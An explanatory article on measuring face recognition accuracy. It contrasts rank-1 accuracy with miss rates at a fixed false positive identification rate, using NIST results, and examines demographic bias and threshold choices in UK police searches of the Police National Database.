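The measures diverge once an agency sets a threshold. NIST's summary of the 2018 tests puts a rank-1 miss rate of 0.31% for NEC beside a miss rate of 5.8% at an FPIR of 0.1%, and it gives 0.52% and 15.6% for Microsoft. In both cases, the two figures belong to different algorithms from the same company. NIST's detailed results allow a cleaner comparison, with each algorithm measured both ways on the same 12 million people:

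| Algorithm | Rank-1 miss rate | Miss rate at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-2 | 0.31% | 7.23% |
| NEC-3 | 0.35% | 5.80% |
| Microsoft-5 | 0.52% | 15.49% |
| Cogent-2 (Thales) | 0.85% | 22.41% |
| Idemia-4 | 1.43% | 16.59% |

Both the size of the errors and the order of the algorithms change between rank 1 and the threshold. NEC-2 is better than NEC-3 at rank 1 but worse at the threshold. Cogent-2 misses far fewer people than Idemia-4 at rank 1 but more at the threshold.

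In most of the extra misses, the software ranked the right person first. Suppose an agency searches with a good photo of a man whose only mugshot is 12 years old. He ranks first with a score of 0.62, and the next candidate scores 0.55. In another search, for a woman who isn't enrolled, the most similar stranger scores 0.68. For the second search to return nobody, the agency must set its threshold above 0.68, and the first search then returns nobody either. The man only has to outscore the other candidates in his own search to rank first, but the threshold applies to every search.

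At an FPIR of 0.1%, the threshold had to be high enough that only about 331 of NIST's 331,254 non-mated searches returned anyone. NEC-3 failed to rank the right person first in about 540 of the 154,549 mated searches, but it missed about 8,960 at this threshold. In at least 8,400 of those misses, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold.

Old photos make it more common for the correct match to rank first but score below the threshold, because a face that has changed gets a lower score. In NIST's test of aging, with photos taken 14 to 18 years apart, Microsoft-4 missed 1.6% of people at rank 1 but 25.9% when the threshold was set for an FPIR of 0.1%. A detective would still find nearly all of these people at the top of the list, but an automatic watchlist using that threshold would fail to flag about a quarter of them.

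NIST counted 28 developers whose 2018 algorithms beat the best algorithm from its previous test on rank-1 misses, but only about 19 whose algorithms beat it on misses at a threshold. NIST suggests that this may be because so many research papers emphasize rank-1 accuracy, which would encourage developers to improve that measure.

### From 640,000 people to 12 million

Gallery size affects the two measures very differently. These are NIST's miss rates for two algorithms as the gallery grows:

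| People enrolled | NEC-3, rank 1 | NEC-3, FPIR of 0.1% | Microsoft-5, rank 1 | Microsoft-5, FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.28% | 2.01% |
| 1.6 million | 0.31% | 0.44% | 0.33% | 2.79% |
| 3 million | 0.32% | 0.49% | 0.37% | 3.47% |
| 6 million | 0.34% | 0.95% | 0.44% | 5.45% |
| 12 million | 0.35% | 5.80% | 0.52% | 15.49% |

The rank-1 miss rates rise slowly with gallery size *N*, and for most algorithms they roughly follow a power law, *a* × *N*^*b*, with a small exponent *b*. Doubling the gallery multiplies the miss rate by 2^*b*, which is an increase of about 3% for NEC-3 (*b* = 0.048) and about 16% for Microsoft-5 (*b* = 0.215). Microsoft-5 is slightly better than NEC-3 in the smallest gallery but clearly worse in the largest, so someone choosing from a small test would have picked the wrong algorithm for a national database.

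The growth is much slower than in the earlier calculation with a fixed *q*, because *q* varies widely between photos. In a clear, recent photo, the right person scores far above any stranger, so adding millions of people makes no difference. In a side view or a badly blurred photo, the right person may already rank below a stranger in a small gallery. Adding people can change the result only for photos between these extremes.

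To keep FPIR fixed as the gallery grows, the agency must also raise its threshold, because each new person is another chance of a false alarm. At an FPIR of 0.1%, NEC-3's miss rate hardly changes up to 3 million people, then rises sixfold between 6 and 12 million. NIST says the reason for this departure from the power law is unknown, but suggests that large galleries include relatives of the people searched for. Identical twins are the extreme case, and in a separate test of 1,066 searches for the twin of an enrolled person, almost all returned the enrolled twin first. If one in 1,000 of the people in the non-mated searches had an identical twin in the gallery, twins alone could produce all the false alarms that an FPIR of 0.1% allows.

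Adding more photos of each person can improve rank-1 accuracy but raise the miss rate at a fixed FPIR. When NIST enrolled every earlier mugshot of the 12 million people, 26.1 million photos in all, NEC-3's rank-1 miss rate fell from 0.35% to 0.16%, but its miss rate at an FPIR of 0.1% rose from 5.80% to 7.88%. Extra photos give the software a better chance of recognizing the right person, but probably also give strangers more chances of a high score. In galleries of up to 3 million people, the extra photos lowered both of NEC-3's miss rates, so an agency testing at that scale would not have seen the trade-off.

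Wrong labels also matter when error rates are this low. NIST inspected 600 mated searches that at least one of the two leading algorithms had missed. In about 15% of them, the two photos clearly showed different people, and in another 30% one of the images was of a tattoo of a face. No algorithm could get these right, so the measured miss rate could not fall below about 0.18%. After NIST removed known bad labels, non-faces and side views, NEC-2's rank-1 miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13% and Microsoft-5's from 0.52% to 0.37%. The correction raised the ratio of Microsoft-5's miss rate to NEC-2's from 1.7 to 2.8.

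### From false match rate to false alarms

The false match rate (FMR) from a verification test gives a rough forecast of the FPIR. Suppose the software compares the probe separately with each of *N* enrolled people. Each stranger fails to match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of them matches is (1 − FMR)^*N*, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

When *N* × FMR is small, this is approximately *N* × FMR. The table gives the results for two FMRs:

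| People enrolled | FPIR if FMR is 1 in a million | FPIR if FMR is 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.01% |
| 12 million | 99.9994% | 0.12% |

An FMR of one in a million is strict enough for a border gate, but in a gallery of 12 million, only about one in 160,000 non-mated searches would correctly return nobody. An FMR of one in 10 billion would bring the FPIR down to 0.12%, close to the level in NIST's strictest results.

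Algorithms did reach that FMR in the 2018 tests. With 26.1 million photos enrolled, NEC-3's miss rate stayed nearly flat until the threshold was strict enough for an FPIR of about 0.25%, then rose quickly at stricter thresholds. NIST calculates that at this FPIR, the 331,254 non-mated searches produced about 828 false positives in 8.6 trillion comparisons, which is an FMR of about one in 10 billion.

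The independence assumption is wrong because all the comparisons in a search share one probe, and some faces and poor images resemble many others. Suppose 1% of probes cause all the false matches and the average FMR is still one in a million. Each of those probes then has an FMR of one in 10,000 and produces about 1,200 false matches among 12 million people. The FPIR is 1%, but the formula gives 99.9994%. The average number of false matches per search, which NIST calls selectivity, is 12 in both cases, so it doesn't show how many searches return a false match.

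The forecast can also be too low if the tester measured the FMR on unrelated people, which leaves out the twins and siblings that a large gallery is likely to include. The formula may fail entirely for programs that do not make *N* separate comparisons but search an index, or adjust the scores to the gallery to keep the FPIR steady as more people join. An agency using such a program should measure the FPIR by running non-mated searches on a gallery as large as its own.

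### Photos taken without cooperation

Mugshots are easy material, since an attendant is present and the person usually faces the camera. NIST also tested webcam images from detention centers, and photographs by journalists and amateurs in which people look away from the camera or hair and hands cover part of the face. The ranges below are for eight of the more accurate algorithms:

| Probes | Rank-1 miss rate | Miss rate at an FPIR of 1% |
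|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.3%–1.1% | 0.4%–2.8% |
| Webcam images | 0.8%–3.9% | 1.3%–10.2% |
| Uncontrolled photographs | 3.3%–8.8% | 30.6%–38.1% |

On the uncontrolled photographs, every algorithm ranked the right person first in more than 90% of searches but missed about a third of the people when the threshold limited false alarms to 1% of non-mated searches. That limit is ten times more lenient than the 0.1% used for the large mugshot gallery, and these photographs were searched against only about 1.1 million people.

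The best algorithm again depended on the measure. Microsoft-5 had the lowest rank-1 miss rate on uncontrolled photographs, 3.3%, but at an FPIR of 1%, Yitu-4 had the lowest miss rate, 30.6%. NEC-3, which was the best on mugshots at that FPIR, had the highest rank-1 miss rate on uncontrolled photographs. A city that wants to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist can't choose software from a ranking on mugshots or from rank-1 accuracy on street photographs.

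Even the right measure may be hard to obtain for surveillance images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy on these images is much lower than in controlled settings and harder to measure.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2018 error rates are out of date because the leading algorithms have improved since. According to Klare, by April 2025 several could match a side view to a gallery of 1.6 million frontal photos with a rank-1 accuracy of about 95%. That is impressive for an investigation, but it does not show how well those algorithms would do on a watchlist.

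The order at the top of NIST's rankings has kept changing. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported gains for Paravision in July 2025, with Viante and Innovatrics joining the leaders. A year later, Biometric Update's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) described a closer contest. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results that August, and SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) adds that it placed first in every type of mugshot search. Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen up the table by September. When the leaders are this close, a small change in the photos or the threshold can reorder them, so a buyer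 needs the miss rate, the FPIR and the gallery size behind any claim of first place.

The gap between the two measures has not disappeared from biometrics. NIST's iris tests, which search for people by the pattern of the eye, give these results for an algorithm in May 2026, with 500,000 people enrolled:

| Probe | Rank-1 miss rate | Miss rate at an FPIR of 1% | Miss rate at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
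| Both eyes | 0.37% | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| One eye | 0.83% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

Using one eye instead of two roughly doubles the misses at rank 1, but multiplies them by more than 18 at an FPIR of 0.1%. The second eye gives the software more to compare, so true matches score well above the most similar strangers. Rank-1 accuracy reflects very little of that advantage.

Singal reports that in October 2026 NIST set a minimum verification accuracy for new participants in its search tests. NIST already required developers in 2019 to demonstrate high accuracy in verification first.

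Klare goes further and argues that measuring the trade-off between FMR and FNMR matters more than any other analysis, because verification performance carries over to nearly every use. This is plausible for programs that search by making separate comparisons. But NIST reports verification results at FMRs of one in 100,000 or one in a million, while a search of 12 million people may need one in 10 billion. Two algorithms can perform equally well at NIST's FMRs and very differently at the lower one. The entry rule can therefore exclude weak software, but it can't replace a search test that includes people who aren't in the database.

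## Errors by ethnic group in a UK police face search

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The database holds some 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software returns the people in the database who look most like the person in it. Some of the people officers search for have never been in custody, so the software should return nobody for them. FPIR measures how often it returns somebody anyway.

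In December 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software. The laboratory, which is the national measurement institute, found that the software ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches for people who were in the database. At one threshold, however, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was more than 100 times as high for Black people as for white people.

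### The people and photographs in the test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID program. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. Of the volunteers, 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The gallery also held about 180,000 real custody photographs, 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups.

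Each volunteer had custody-style pictures, phone and camera pictures, and usually selfies. For the mated searches, the laboratory enrolled one custody-style picture of each volunteer in the gallery and searched with the other 3,513 pictures. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, it left the volunteer's own picture out of the gallery, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

The pictures were easier to match than much police evidence. Every face was in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Hit rates on blurred stills from security cameras would probably be lower.

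### Results at two thresholds

The laboratory compared groups mainly at two similarity thresholds, 0.90 and 0.80. It counted a hit when the right person was among the first two candidates and scored above the threshold.

| Group | Hit rate at 0.90 | Hit rate at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
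| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| All women | 92.9% | 98.9% | 3.8% |
| All men | 90.8% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Aged 12–20 | 90.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 5.2% |
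| Aged 30–41 | 93.9% | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 91.4% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was zero for every group, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found. It missed 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people, a statistically significant difference. Miss rates did not differ significantly by sex or age.

At a threshold of 0.80, hit rates were nearly equal across groups, but false alarm rates differed. The gaps between white people and the other two groups, between women and men, and between people over and under 42 were all significant. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* lists older people among those with higher error rates, but the oldest group had by far the lowest FPIR of the four age groups.

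The FPIR was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit by ethnicity alone would have understated the rate for Black women and overstated it for Black men. In Gender Shades, the separate results by sex and by skin color similarly understated the errors.

### How an overall rate hides the gap

Suppose that 90% of non-mated searches are for white people, 5% for Asian people and 5% for Black people. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR would be

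0.90 × 0.04% + 0.05 × 4.0% + 0.05 × 5.5% = 0.51%

About one search in 200 would produce a false alarm, and 93% of those false alarms would come from the 10% of searches that are for Asian or Black people.

At a looser threshold of 0.70, 34% of non-mated searches returned somebody when the laboratory used equal numbers of searches for each ethnic group and sex. The figure fell to 13% when it reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, which are mostly of white men. A police force using the same software and threshold could therefore report a much lower FPIR than the laboratory did.

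London's Metropolitan Police uses a different system for its live cameras, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports 10 false alerts among 3.1 million images, which the force presents as an error rate of 0.0003%. Eight of the 10 people were Black or from another ethnic minority. If half of the faces scanned belonged to minorities, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve them by chance about 5% of the time. Ten alerts are too few to prove bias, but the overall error rate doesn't rule it out.

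### Why rank-1 accuracy misses it

Rank-1 accuracy is measured only on mated searches, so it excludes these false alarms, which occur in non-mated searches. The Cognitec software failed to rank the right person first in three of 3,513 mated searches, one each for a white woman, a Black woman and a Black man. Rank-1 accuracy was therefore almost identical in every group.

This can happen even if strangers in one group get very high scores. Suppose the most similar stranger to a Black woman scores 0.82 and the most similar stranger to a white woman scores 0.70. If both women are enrolled and their own photographs score 0.95, the correct photograph ranks first in both searches. If neither is enrolled, a search with a threshold of 0.80 returns a stranger for the Black woman and nobody for the white woman.

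Even with a threshold, the hit rate doesn't show how false positives differ between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had a slightly higher hit rate than white women (99.4% versus 98.6%) but about 100 times the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

### One threshold, different false-alarm rates

A threshold produces equal false-alarm rates only if pairs of different people get similar scores in every group. In the laboratory's test, most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. If the software is worse at telling two Black women apart than at telling two white men apart, a larger share of the pairs of Black women will score above any fixed threshold. A shortage of Black women in the training data could cause this, but the laboratory did not investigate causes.

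Even a moderate difference in scores between groups can produce a very large ratio between their FPIRs. Suppose the highest score given to a stranger in each search follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and the curve for Black people is centred 1.25 standard deviations higher. A threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the white average gives an FPIR of 12% for white people and 52% for Black people. Raising it to 2.0 gives 2.3% and 23%, and raising it to 2.8 gives 0.3% and 6%. The ratio rises from about 4 to 24 with the same two curves because the threshold is now far out in the tail of the white curve.

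The measured rates behave in much the same way:

| Threshold | White FPIR | Black FPIR | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | about 140 |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | undefined |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | undefined |

The threshold of 0.80 looks much worse than 0.70 when judged by the ratio of error rates between groups, but much better when judged by the difference. For someone at risk of a false match, 0.80 is better, because the FPIR is lower in every group. The ratio is useful for showing who bears the remaining errors, but it becomes unstable when one rate is close to zero. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as one would expect if every false alarm among the 168 white volunteers came from one person's photographs. One more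 such person would have halved the ratio. The laboratory found the gap highly significant, but "a hundredfold" is only a rough measure of its size.

Ratios also grow when evaluators compare more narrowly defined groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system in March 2025. Among women from West Africa who were older than 65, that system's false positive rate was 358 times its rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. The gap is an important warning for those women, but the ratio can't be compared with one between two broad ethnic groups. A table showing each group's rate and the number of people it is based on avoids these problems.

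A separate threshold for each group would remove only part of the gap. At 0.85, Asian women had a hit rate of 98.8% and no false alarms, which is about as good as the results for white women at 0.80. Black women at 0.85 had a hit rate of 98.0% and an FPIR of 1.2%, both worse than the figures for white women at 0.80. The software seems to give Asian women higher scores in general, which a higher threshold can offset. With Black women, it seems to be worse at telling one person from another. Separate thresholds would also require an officer to judge the ethnicity of an unknown person from what may be a poor picture.

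### From the test gallery to the police database

A false match harms the enrolled person the software wrongly returns, because that person could become a suspect. The laboratory therefore also reweighted the non-mated searches to match arrests and counted who appeared as the first candidate. The first column below is calculated from the arrest numbers it used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong first candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong first candidates, threshold 0.70 |
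|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

White men are still the largest group among the wrong candidates because police search for them most often. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but at a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the wrong candidates is nine times their share of arrests.

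The table also shows that applying a threshold reduces false alarms for every group, but those that remain fall more heavily on the groups with high stranger scores. Without a threshold, FPIR is 100% for every group, so there is no gap between them.

These results come from a gallery with equal numbers from each group, unlike the police database. If the database's 19 million photographs had the same mix as arrests, it would hold about 190,000 of Black women and 2.5 million of white women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. If false matches also occurred only within a group and all comparisons were independent, FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for white women. The ratio between the two rates would shrink from about 100 to 6, but the difference would grow from 10 to 41 percentage points. Neither assumption is quite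 right, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why someone needs to measure FPIR by group on the real database.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. In September 2024 the laboratory found that the search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained about getting fewer leads.

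The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the change reduced bias by race, age and gender but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police forces said a tactic that used to work now "returned results of limited benefit".

A possible match can be the wrong person, so the drop from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads police lost. Out of 1,000 searches, 420 stopped returning anyone and 140 still returned somebody. If the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, with a 92% hit rate and no false alarms, about 152 of the 1,000 searches were for people in the database. The lower threshold would have found about 11 more of those people, and the other 409 lost leads would have been wrong.

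But police pictures are often worse than those used in the laboratory. If 560 of the 1,000 searches were mated, meaning the person was in the database, and the higher threshold found only a quarter of those people, nearly all the lost leads could have been correct. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Police could have checked how many of the extra leads were correct. Without that figure, neither side can say how many correct leads the higher threshold lost.

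Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the tool is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and said that wrong matches also waste police time. According to The Telegraph, the police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, said the technology seemed to have gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". The ICO, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

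The Home Office defends the searches by citing human review and the replacement of the software. A trained operator and then an investigating officer examine every possible match, and police treat the result as intelligence that needs supporting evidence. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

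Human review reduces the number of errors but does not necessarily reduce the ratio between groups. In 1,000 non-mated searches for each group at a threshold of 0.80, reviewers would see a wrong candidate in 99 searches for Black women and one for white women. If they caught 95% of the errors in both groups, about five would remain for Black women and 0.05 for white women, which is still a ratio of about 100.

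The Home Office says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office says the hit rate is over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. Police are therefore probably using a threshold at which the FPIR for Black women was around 10% or more, even in the small test gallery.

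### The replacement from Idemia

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests it with similar methods and data. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups, but gives no hit rates or FPIRs.

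Cognitec's old software partly meets the same standard. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no significant differences in FPIR between groups, and at 0.90 there were no false alarms. But hit rates at 0.90 differed between groups. To show that Idemia's software is better, the Home Office would need to report each group's hit rate and FPIR at the threshold police will use.

"No significant variation" also does not mean that the groups have equal error rates. With about 400 volunteers, even fairly large differences can be statistically insignificant. Cognitec's hit rate at 0.90 was 90.1% for Black women and 83.0% for Black men, but the laboratory did not count this seven-point gap as significant (p = 0.051). By November 2026 the claim was stronger. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "without bias" and says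 forces can start using it in 2027.

Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its program are more accurate and much less biased. The police were still using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, so an upgrade might also have narrowed the gap.

*Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory's earlier test of NEC software found no demographic variation in searches of this kind. That finding would be reassuring if the test covered non-mated searches at a working threshold, but not if it covered only rank-1 accuracy, because Cognitec's software would also have shown no demographic variation on that measure.

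### NIST's comparison of algorithms

NIST had studied the problem on a much larger scale in 2019, in its report IR 8280. An annex, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), describes searches of a gallery with 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40. NIST ran 100,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated searches for each group, compared with 3,914 non-mated searches in the UK test. NIST also used other galleries to compare Black women with Black men and white women with white men.

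For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold to give white men a chosen FPIR, such as 0.3% or 3%, then plotted both groups' errors at that threshold and joined the two results with a line. A vertical line means the groups have the same FPIR and differ only in misses, while a horizontal line means they have the same miss rate and differ only in false alarms. The plots show more than a single ratio would, because a group can have more false alarms but fewer misses at the same threshold, as Asian people did with Cognitec's software.

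CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports that false positives across NIST's tests could differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* describes significant differences in some of them, while the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasizes that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences. A buyer therefore can't assume that a particular program lacks a large gap, even if its rank-1 accuracy is high.

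### The inspectors' report and the planned law

In response to the laboratory's findings, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on Guardian coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence, not evidence. Some checked too little before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

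This weakens the Home Office's argument that human review protects people from the algorithm's bias, although the inspectors found heavy reliance in only a few cases. They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

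According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the higher threshold of 2024, which suggests that police have not gone back to that threshold. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the chiefs' council, said police remained committed to using the technology responsibly, and he welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

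A week before the inspectors reported, the government had set out its plans in reply to a public consultation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a law with specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body, which could seek an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police technologies would also need rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

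William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. How much protection the tests give depends on those standards. If they require only equal rank-1 accuracy, the software that produced false alarms in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women would pass.
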